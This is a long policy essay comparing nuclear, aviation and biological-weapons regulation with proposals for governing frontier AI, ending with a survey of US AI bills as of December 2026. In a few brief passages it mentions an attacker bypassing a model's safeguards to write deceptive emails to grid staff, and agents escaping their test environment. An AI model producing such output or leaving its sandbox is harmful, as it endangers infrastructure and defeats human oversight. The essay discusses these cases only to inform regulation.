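In Ortega's example, a company claims that its model's safeguards resist manipulation, then finds that an attacker has used the model to write deceptive emails to staff at an electricity grid. This casts doubt on the claim, so it counts as an incident. The company must telephone a government agency within 24 hours, and does so after six. The agency warns the grid's operator and passes the attacker's details to the police. About three weeks later, the agency investigates, using the company's logs and direct access to the model, and finds the trick that got past the safeguards. It can then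 require all relevant developers to test for the same trick and correct their safety cases.

The definition's weakness is that a company could have fewer incidents by making fewer claims. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that, before release, the agency check that each case makes certain broad claims. That would help, but Ortega does not say how strong the evidence against a claim must be before the company has to report it. The proposal also does not cover models with published weights or specify how hard a developer must look for incidents.

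More seriously, it applies only from public release, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face attack. Ortega notes that companies could write similar cases for internal use, and the events of 2026 have made this necessary. If OpenAI had claimed in writing that its agents could not leave their test environment, the first outside connection would have counted as an incident, even before anyone knew what the agents were doing.

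Ortega also gives investigation and rule-making to the same agency, as in nuclear regulation. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, while the FAA writes the rules. The drawback is that the FAA can reject the board's advice, but the separation lets investigators criticise the regulator. An agency that had approved an AI model would be poorly placed to judge whether its approval had contributed to a disaster.

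### How nuclear operators pay

Even a good stop order may come after someone has been hurt. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act and, over the following decades, moved most of the cost of covering reactor accidents from the government to the nuclear industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current arrangement.

Reactor owners take on all liability for nuclear damage to the public. After a severe release they must also waive most of their legal defences, so in practice they are strictly liable and victims do not have to prove fault. But the waiver applies only to an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and the NRC decided that Three Mile Island was not one.

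Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance, the most that insurers will sell. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025. The policies cover accidents that result from theft or sabotage as well. If the damage exceeds $500 million, every operator in the country helps to pay, up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors:

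$500 million + (95 × $158 million) ≈ $15.5 billion

A surcharge of 5 percent can raise the total to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress would decide whether to pay more, and the Act does not specify a source for the money. Operators pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full $158 million would take over six years.

Three Mile Island has been the largest test of nuclear liability insurance so far. By the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, insurers were ready to cover their living expenses. The insurers asked people to return any unspent money and got several thousand dollars back. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, all from the first layer of insurance.

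The system could not cover the damages from a much larger accident. Public damages from Fukushima have exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that compensation for a similar American accident, with three reactors at one site, would be limited to $47.8 billion. Victims would depend on Congress for nearly half of what they were owed.

### Trout's proposal for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes copying much of this for frontier AI. The developer alone would be liable for a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims would not need to prove fault. The law would require the developer to buy insurance and would cap its liability.

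The insurance matters because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $50 million. A $60 million safety programme that halves the risk would cut the expected damage by $500 million but the company's expected loss by only $25 million, so the company has no financial reason to adopt it. The programme still saves the company something because it makes the disaster less likely. Reddy's claim that further safety spending saves a firm nothing once possible damages exceed what it can pay is true only of measures that make a disaster smaller.

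Now suppose the law requires $200 billion of insurance, and the insurer charges the expected payout of $200 million a year. Halving the risk saves the company $100 million in premiums, and the programme pays for itself. This works only if the insurer can tell that the risk has fallen. Trout expects insurers to find out whether it has, because a disaster would cost them so much. He also expects them to inspect companies, pay for safety research and press for stricter rules. He does not claim they could replace a regulator.

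Insurers may not want to cover AI companies. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough cover, and that some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. He suggests that the companies form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and that the government force insurers to provide joint cover if they do not. Trout now works for an AI insurance start-up, though he completed the research before he joined.

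A mutual would have far fewer members than the nuclear pool. Five AI companies would have to promise $3 billion each to match the $15 billion that 95 reactors provide, and $40 billion each to reach $200 billion. Anthropic raised twice that amount in November. But an AI disaster would probably destroy much of the value of all five companies just when they had to pay, so the money should be set aside beforehand. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which can provide that money. Investors earn a high return on the money they put up, but lose that money if a specified event happens.

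### Proving the cause and pricing the risk

Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove that a company was careless, but they still have to prove that it caused their loss. After Three Mile Island, about 2,000 people sued over illnesses they blamed on the radiation. In 1996 a federal judge dismissed their claims because they could not show that they had received doses high enough to cause their illnesses.

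Causation could be harder to prove with AI. An attacker might combine two companies' models with an openly published model and ordinary hacking tools, then delete the records. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that insurers and customers may disagree about what counts as an AI incident. A law could require developers to keep logs, and could presume that a model caused the harm if its developer had failed to keep them. It could also settle in advance who pays if someone steals a model's weights. Kierans and colleagues regard nuclear liability as a precedent for holding operators responsible when they neglect security.

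Critics of Price-Anderson call its liability cap a subsidy, because operators do not pay for the worst accidents they might cause. Trout answers that bankruptcy limits what any company pays, so a cap far above a company's worth, with insurance behind it, still makes the company pay more than it otherwise would. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful. His argument holds as long as the cap is that high. If Congress copied the nuclear figure of about $16 billion for companies that can raise $81 billion in one share sale, it would protect them from bills they could afford.

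Insurers also have to set a price without a history of losses. Trout notes that nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, and argues that this was more accurate than the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 1 in 20,000. But the study's figure was for core melts, and the actual rate of major accidents, about 1 in 6,700, is closer to that figure than to the insurers' estimate. The insurers may have been right about a broader class of events, but that is weak grounds for trusting them to price rare catastrophes.

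Insurance can make reporting worse. Trout describes how some cyber insurers provide lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This protects the company in court, but it learns less about how to prevent another attack. Compulsory reporting makes this practice harder, so a legislature that introduces the insurance should also require reporting.

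### Harm that nobody can repay

Some possible losses exceed any of these funds. Trout (2026) notes that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost about $10 billion worldwide, which the nuclear pool could cover. But the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, about 1,000 times the pool. A government could borrow to pay part of such a loss. If AI killed most people or permanently took power from them, there would be no working court, no solvent insurer and perhaps nobody to make a claim.

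In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) accepts that governments could not pay for an uninsurable AI catastrophe either, and looks for ways to charge developers before one happens. The law professor Gabriel Weil would let juries award extra damages for smaller accidents that nearly became one. Trout thinks this might violate the constitutional right to due process and lead companies to spend the money on lawyers rather than safety. He would instead charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on its estimated risk. Nuclear operators once paid the government for cover based on their reactors' power output, not their risk, which gave them no reason to run the reactors more safely.

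Experts, including the developers, would supply the risk estimates in a yearly survey. Respondents would earn a bonus for choosing an answer that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. If they expected 10 percent of the group to choose "above 1 in 1,000" and 30 percent did, those 30 percent would earn the bonus. In theory, respondents do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do so too. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own answer when setting its fee. Honest answers can still be wrong. The experts whom the Atomic Energy Commission polled about reactor accidents in the 1950s were guessing, even though they had no reason to lie.

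The fee also works poorly for the harm that worries people most, human extinction. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million. For 8 billion people that comes to $80,000 trillion, without counting future generations. The fee for a training run with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone would then be $8 trillion, which no company could pay. A fee of $1 billion would be high enough only if the chance were about 1 in 80 million or lower. If officials believe the risk is anywhere near 1 in 10,000, they should forbid the training run.

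## Keeping limits in force against cost and competition

A government that forbids a dangerous training run has to keep forbidding it while companies lose money and foreign rivals carry on. Some safety limits fail because they are too strict and cost more than they save. Others start out sound but weaken as officials give way to industry or to fear of falling behind another country. Critics accuse American nuclear regulators of both failures.

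### What made American reactors so expensive

Opponents of AI licensing can point to nuclear power as a useful technology that regulators priced out of the market. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus assembled the broadest data on construction costs, covering 349 reactors in seven countries, adjusted for inflation and excluding interest. In the United States, among plants finished before the Three Mile Island accident, the cost per kilowatt nearly tripled between reactors begun in 1967 and those begun in 1972. Reactors still under construction at the time of the accident generally cost even more. In South Korea, costs fell by about half over several decades. The study concluded that nuclear technology does not inevitably become more expensive.

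Much of the American increase therefore came before the accident, and later rules cannot explain that part. But regulators were already tightening requirements in the late 1960s, and the study does not measure what any particular rule cost.

Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler replied in 2017 that the study relied on misleading data from early demonstration reactors and hid the real cost of construction by leaving out interest. The omission matters because delay is one of the main ways a regulator can make a plant more expensive. If a company borrows at 8 percent and spends $5 billion at an even pace, interest adds about $1.4 billion over six years of construction and about $3.2 billion over twelve.

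Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020) that indirect expenses, such as engineering and the supervision of workers, caused 72 percent of the increase in American nuclear plant construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. At recent plants, workers completed as little as a thirteenth of the work the industry had expected.

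These categories overlap, which makes it hard to say how much of the increase regulators caused. If a new rule arrives halfway through construction, workers may have to tear out finished pipes and wait for new drawings, and the accounts will record this as low productivity, just as they would bad management. None of the three papers estimates how much the extra spending reduced accident risk, so they cannot show whether the rules were too strict.

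Late changes seem to be especially expensive, so an AI regulator should settle its tests before a company starts a large training run and change them afterwards only if it learns of a serious danger.

### Deaths from the fuel burned instead

If a rule stops a nuclear plant, a coal plant may run in its place. In 1980, the NRC's expert committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant causes 10 to 200 deaths a year. At that rate, cancelling one reactor could lead to 400 to 8,000 deaths over 40 years if coal replaced all of its electricity.

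Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution worldwide between 1971 and 2009. That is a strong argument for nuclear power but weak evidence about regulation, because governments had licensed the plants that prevented those deaths.

The economist Edson Severnini studied the Tennessee Valley Authority's 1985 shutdown of its Browns Ferry and Sequoyah nuclear plants, which came during the stricter inspections that followed Three Mile Island. Coal plants replaced most of the lost electricity. Severnini found that in the counties where pollution rose most, babies born afterwards weighed about 130 grams less on average. He did not estimate how likely an accident would have been if the reactors had kept running, so his study can't show whether the shutdown did more harm than good.

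Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity after Fukushima. In a 2019 working paper, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the resulting pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The German government closed the plants for political reasons, not because a safety rule required it. The case also gives one reason for strict regulation, because an accident in Japan led to the closures. A serious AI accident could likewise lead governments to ban harmless uses along with dangerous ones.

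### The order to rewrite the rules

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise all of its regulations within 18 months. He gave his reasons in *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). Companies completed 133 reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those it authorised later had entered commercial operation. Trump accused the NRC of guarding against "the most remote risks" while ignoring the pollution from other fuels. He wanted to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050, partly to power AI.

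Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, but utilities finished only the two at Vogtle. The other twelve went unfinished mostly because of cost, cheap natural gas or weak demand, so the low number of completed reactors is weaker evidence against the NRC than it seems. Executives still complain about the time licensing takes. Joe Dominguez, who runs the largest American nuclear operator, said companies were answering "silly questions, not the important ones", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

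Under the order, the NRC must decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an existing one within a year. It may pause a deadline only if the applicant causes the delay, and caps on its hourly fees enforce the deadlines. The agency can still refuse an application, but if it is short of staff, it may find approval easier to defend than a refusal based on unfinished work. FedScoop reports that the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more NRC jobs. An AI law with deadlines should state that an application fails if the developer has not supplied the required evidence in time.

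Trump also told the NRC to make "facilitating nuclear power" part of its mission, which partly revives the conflict of interest that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. In June 2025 he dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners, without giving a cause.

Under a rule of 17 November 2026, the NRC's committee of outside experts would no longer routinely review licence renewals or NRC safety research, and would lose its right to propose new regulations and get an answer within 90 days. The NRC chairman, Ho Nieh, says this will focus the committee's expertise on the issues that matter most. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) puts the savings at less than $400,000 a year, a small gain for losing an independent check.

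In March 2026 the NRC said it was on target to finish the new rules by the 23 November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September, the schedule in Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) showed more than a dozen of them delayed into 2027.

| Change | Main effect | Position in early December 2026 |
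|---|---|---|
| Optional licensing route for new reactors | Relies much more on probabilistic risk assessment | Published in March |
| Contested hearings | Must finish in 6, 12 or 18 months | Applies to cases opened from 3 December |
| Data from government test reactors | Companies can reuse it in licence applications | Final rule approved in October |
| Expert committee | Fewer reviews | Due on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections |
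| Plant security | Lighter requirements | Final rule scheduled for January 2027 |
| Radiation protection | No duty to reduce doses below the limits | Final rule scheduled for February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing and inspection | Faster licensing and less inspection | Final rule scheduled for February 2027 |

During the rule-making, the NRC dropped two proposals that would have restricted public participation in hearings, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). One would have stopped people without law degrees from representing organisations, and the other would have made objectors argue their whole case before the NRC decided whether to hear them. But hearings will start sooner, without waiting for NRC staff to finish their technical review, so objectors may have to challenge a design before they can read the staff's assessment of it.

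The NRC credits the reforms with quick results. Power Magazine lists 18 licence renewals in the first year and a review of the Robinson plant that took less than 12 months. These were existing plants with long records, so reviews of new designs will be a harder test of the deadlines.

### Dropping the duty to go below the limit

American radiation rules limit doses to 5 rem a year for a worker and 0.1 rem for a member of the public. They also require keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) below those limits. Both requirements assume that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe level.

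Trump called the model flawed and told the NRC to consider fixed thresholds instead. The agency concluded that the evidence does not support a threshold below which radiation is safe, as Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains, and kept the model and the existing limits. It had reached the same conclusion in a long review that ended in 2021, and dropping the model without new evidence would have been hard to defend in court. But in July 2026 the NRC proposed to abolish ALARA, which the Energy Department has already stopped using, according to McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026).

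Nieh compares ALARA to a rule that drivers must go as far below the speed limit as they reasonably can, which leaves them unsure whether 50 or 25 miles an hour is slow enough. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, agrees that people interpret "reasonable" differently and that companies had to take ever stricter precautions. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that without ALARA, companies will lose their incentive to protect people beyond the minimum. Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) quotes all three.

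Exposed workers at American nuclear plants receive roughly 0.1 rem a year on average, far below the legal limit of 5 rem. On the usual estimate of a 5 percent risk of fatal cancer per 100 rem, each year of work at the average dose adds a lifetime risk of 1 in 20,000, compared with 1 in 400 at the limit.

Nieh does not expect existing plants to change much, and he is probably right, because their shielding is already in place. Doses are more likely to rise at new reactors. He told reporters that the clearer rule will inform the choice of shielding and materials (The Daily Record, *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation*, 2026). The NRC could have removed the ambiguity more cautiously by stating how much a company must spend to avoid a given dose.

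So far the fixed numbers have survived political pressure better than the open-ended duty. Capability thresholds for AI may need a similar duty, because a model just below a threshold can still be dangerous. But legislators should define that duty precisely enough to defend it. They should also put the main limits in a statute, because executive orders are easier to reverse. In May 2025 Trump used them to loosen nuclear rules and tighten those on gain-of-function research, and a later president could undo either change. A company can withdraw a promise even more easily, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

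### Whether demand for AI is weakening nuclear safety

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, argue that AI companies' demand for electricity is driving governments to relax nuclear safety. The two safety engineers make several separate objections:

- Governments are reconsidering the radiation model and ALARA without a tested replacement.
- Regulators are losing their independence in the name of an AI race.
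- AI companies are investing in the nuclear firms that will supply them, which could compromise those firms' attention to safety.
- Companies want language models to draft licensing documents, although engineers are supposed to learn whether a plant is safe by working through the argument themselves.

They add that rushing may still not supply the power in time. AI companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts by 2028, but a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop. Small modular reactors might be quicker to build, but only five are running worldwide.

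Nieh told an interviewer that the NRC was making the reforms because of urgent demand for electricity from AI, data centres and industry. A companion order lets the defence and energy departments approve, with no direct role for the NRC, reactors on federal land, including some for AI data centres.

But AI is only one cause. The industry had complained about ALARA for decades, and Congress told the NRC in 2024 not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. Guerra and Khlaaf feared that the NRC would discard the radiation model, but the NRC has since reaffirmed the model. No accident has yet shown that the new rules are unsafe. Guerra and Khlaaf's hardest point to answer is that if most new reactors cannot run before the 2030s, the government has time to test a replacement before it abolishes ALARA.

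### Staying ahead of China

In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls American AI laboratories "our shield" against foreign systems and says the best protection is for them to keep a substantial lead. If an American limit slowed only American companies, a Chinese developer could reach the same dangerous ability later and with fewer precautions.

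How much a rule would reduce the American lead depends on what it delays. Suppose that American companies are eight months ahead, as the government's tests of DeepSeek's V4 Pro suggested. A 60-day review before each public release would shorten that lead by 60 days only once, because research can continue during the review. But if a company must wait 90 days before each new model may help build the next, and it builds two generations a year, it could lose up to six months every year. At that rate, the lead would be gone in about 16 months if China kept its pace.

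Some limits help protect the American lead, such as rules against stealing model weights, which also keep the weights from Chinese developers. Bessent's argument is therefore a poor reason to reject security rules, a moderate reason to keep release reviews short, and a serious reason to oppose long pauses that bind only American companies. The usual answer is to apply limits to both countries, and aviation regulation has the best record of doing that.

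### How aviation makes common rules hold

The Chicago Convention of 1944 led to the creation of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in 1947, as The Straits Times recounts. Under the convention, each country controls its own airspace. It must recognise the certificates that other countries give to aircraft and crews, but only if those countries meet ICAO's minimum standards.

ICAO cannot fine or ground airlines. Since 1999 it has audited how well governments supervise their airlines, and it publishes its most serious concerns. Other countries then decide how to respond. If a country fails a separate American assessment, its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. The European Union bans unsafe airlines altogether. In 2007 it banned every Indonesian airline after a series of crashes in Indonesia. It lifted the ban for the first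 airlines in 2009 and for the last in 2018, after Indonesia had improved its oversight. The crashes also gave Indonesia a reason to improve, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the ban alone.

Countries can also use access to their markets as leverage over the United States. European regulators did their own review of the 737 MAX and kept it grounded for two months after the FAA had cleared it, and Boeing had little choice but to cooperate.

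The system works because an airline that wants foreign passengers has to land where foreign officials can inspect it, so it is much less effective against a country whose airlines have already lost those passengers. In 2022 ICAO published a serious concern about Russia, which had re-registered hundreds of leased foreign aircraft without the consent of the countries where they were registered. Russian airlines kept flying those aircraft within Russia.

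### Treaties that rely on goodwill

Nuclear safety has no equivalent penalty. Countries that join the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety report on their own plants and question one another about the reports at meetings every three years. They can also invite reviewers from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Reviewers who visited Japan in 2007 judged its nuclear regulator to be effectively independent, although they suggested making this clearer in law. The 2011 Fukushima accident exposed that regulator's collusion with the industry. Switzerland then proposed a binding duty to upgrade old reactors, but the United States and Russia opposed it, and in 2015 the members settled for a non-binding declaration.

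The Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned biological weapons since 1975, is weaker still because it provides for no routine inspections. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would fail to catch violators and would expose American companies' secrets. Both objections would come up again over AI, since a laboratory or a data centre can use the same equipment for permitted and forbidden work.

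### What could hold the United States and China to limits on AI

The closest AI equivalent to a landing right is access to advanced chips. Belfield proposes an agreement under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import them. He notes that many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, while goods on the nuclear control list have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. A few governments could therefore cut off almost any country that refused to join.

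The United States currently uses chip controls for a different purpose. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department again tightened China's access to chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, is the best China can buy with a licence, and that China is ordering few of them while it tries to build its own.

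China gains nothing by adopting safety rules if the United States will withhold the best chips anyway. To use chips the way aviation regulators use landing rights, the United States would have to offer China more chips in return for inspections, and give up part of the lead that Bessent wants to protect. The offer will also lose value as Chinese chips improve.

The American and Chinese governments are trying something more modest. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their statements side by side, and they nearly match except in what they call the technology. Bessent later said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet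 Sputnik. In November Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not take major military actions without a person involved. None of these announcements included inspections or penalties.

The incident channel resembles the 1986 treaty on nuclear accidents, which obliges countries to warn others of radiation that may cross their borders. Swedish instruments detected the fallout from Chernobyl before Moscow announced the accident, so governments knew the next one would be hard to hide. An AI attack can be harder to trace, as Hugging Face found. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to make their companies report serious incidents. Otherwise Washington might have nothing to pass on. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks September's results may be close to the most that relations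 now allow.

The United States can adopt one part of the aviation system without China's agreement. Congress could require any company that offers a frontier model to American customers to hold the same licence, wherever it trained the model. American developers would then not lose their home market to less careful foreign rivals, and a Chinese company that wanted American customers would have to accept inspection. The rule would not affect weights already published, or models that China uses only at home or for its military.

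## Judging the AI laws proposed by December 2026

In the first week of December 2026, members of Congress published two bills that would let the government block a dangerous AI model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes them as the strongest and most comprehensive so far, but both are still proposals. A company training a frontier model in the United States today must obey a few state laws and can cooperate voluntarily with the federal government, but it does not need anyone's permission.

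### What is already law

The European Union has the strictest rules in force. Its AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and adds duties for models that pose systemic risk, usually those trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to ask developers to restrict or withdraw a model, and to fine those that refuse. But developers do not need approval to release a model, so the Commission may discover a danger only when customers are already using the model.

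California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents, and send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The state can fine a company that breaks these rules, but it cannot stop a model, and each company writes its own framework. Much therefore depends on how strictly officials apply the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argues that California's choices here will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

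New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has passed SB 315, an audit law for frontier AI. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* treats its passage as a sign that opponents who blocked federal rules only moved the fight to the states.

The federal measures are voluntary. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI security. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the order told agencies to design a scheme that lets developers give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Under the White House accord of 29 September, leading AI companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31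 December to hire those auditors, but companies that miss the deadline break no law.

### Whether companies already need approval

One of the December bills, the MONITOR Act, would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They are wrong about what that approach legally requires, because the June order disclaims mandatory approval and the accord is not enforceable.

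They may be closer to the truth about what happens in practice. An administration has many ways to hurt a company that displeases it, and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes Anthropic as the target of "a capricious executive branch". A company in that position might not dare to release a model if officials objected. Officials would then in effect be approving models without published grounds, a deadline or an appeal, which are safeguards courts look for when a licence affects speech. If companies already need unofficial permission, that is a reason to pass a statute, which could at least include those safeguards.

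### The proposals side by side

Three of the bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

- **The SAFE AI Act** comes from Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. They released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, but have not introduced it.
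- **The MONITOR Act** comes from Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, who introduced it on 3 December.
- **The FRONTIER Act** dates from July, when Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined.

Two narrower bills have sponsors from both parties. The American AI Security Act would send new models to the National Security Agency (NSA) for review, and the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) shut systems down. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill to legislators, and the draft leaked in October.

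In the table, the first two rows are law, the next two are voluntary and the last six are proposals.

| Measure | What triggers it | At which stage | Against what standard | Who checks | Who can stop the model | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | From training onwards, for models offered in the EU | Legal duties to assess and reduce systemic risk | The developer; the Commission can run its own tests | The Commission, within the EU | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
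| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Before release, with summaries on internal use | The developer's own published framework | The developer | Nobody | Since January 2026 |
| June executive order | Frontier models that the scheme covers | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access | None that binds | The government, if the developer agrees | Nobody | Signed 2 June 2026 |
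| White House accord | A company's signature | Continuing | The company's internal controls | Auditors whom the company hires | Only the company | Signed 29 September 2026; auditors due by 31 December |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models | Before internal use and before release | Safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary | Emergency powers almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
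| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Before release | Conditions for federal approval | Independent verification organisations | The government, by refusing approval | Introduced 3 December 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | More than 10^26 operations; duties grow with company size | Continuing audits and incident reports | No binding federal safety standard | Independent verification organisations | The Commerce Department | Outline published 19 November 2026 |
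| American AI Security Act | Models that Commerce will define | Before release and after substantial changes | The NSA's recommendations | The NSA | The government, unless it misses its deadline | Introduced 10 November 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million in training computation and $500 million in yearly revenue from the system | After an incident outside testing | A working means of shutdown | The company, which reports incidents | DHS | Rules due 90 days after enactment |
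| Anthropic's leaked draft | Frontier developers | Assessments of models and company practices | None that Commerce may set | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if Commerce asks | Leaked 16 October 2026; not introduced |

### Where the bills differ most

In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and other advocacy groups set out four minimum requirements against which these bills can be judged: binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, examination of models before both internal and external use, and freedom for states to go further. The SAFE draft comes closest to meeting all four. The FRONTIER Act fails the first because it has no binding federal safety standards, and Anthropic's draft fails most of the requirements.

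Without a government standard, an auditor can only check whether a company does what it said it would do. The July version of the FRONTIER Act requires published descriptions of models, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. A company with a weak framework could get a clean audit by following that framework. The July text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), also excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere. That exclusion is sensible for a textbook chapter on viruses, but a model that explains the chapter and corrects a user's mistakes may add a danger that comparing texts would not reveal.

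The bills also differ in who does the checking. The SAFE draft puts government evaluators inside the companies, whereas MONITOR relies on private bodies. This is a little surprising, because in September MONITOR's sponsor, Schiff (2026), praised "truly independent monitors" within AI companies and said that every company should have to accept them, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, private bodies would at least need a government licence.

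The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with the option of 30 more, after which the company could release the model even if the review was unfinished. This would protect companies from endless delay and help the law survive a free-speech challenge. But Congress or a president could weaken the law by leaving the NSA short of reviewers. It would be safer to let the agency extend the deadline further if it explained in writing, to a court if necessary, what it still needed to find out.

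SAFE is also the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grow or the resources it puts into developing them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs would be easier to check than limits on ability but, like computing thresholds, would weaken as methods improved.

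CAISI would need a reliable way to measure the growth of AI systems' abilities before it could set sensible limits on them. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a more modest bill, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems research and develop their own successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill would not slow AI developers down, but it would give CAISI that kind of information.

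The main weakness of SAFE is its timetable. Most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, long enough for several generations of models to appear. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but at first would have no evaluators in the companies to advise when to use them. Congress could start incident reporting and evaluators' access to the companies earlier, because both depend much less on detailed standards.

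### What Anthropic has asked for

Dario Amodei has made two public proposals for regulation, and between them his company circulated a considerably weaker private draft. The first public proposal, from June 2026, was the FAA-style system in which the government could block or reverse a release.

Under the draft that Politico published on 16 October, only a federal court could block a model, and the Commerce Department would have to petition it with a detailed case that the model was dangerous. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the independent evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

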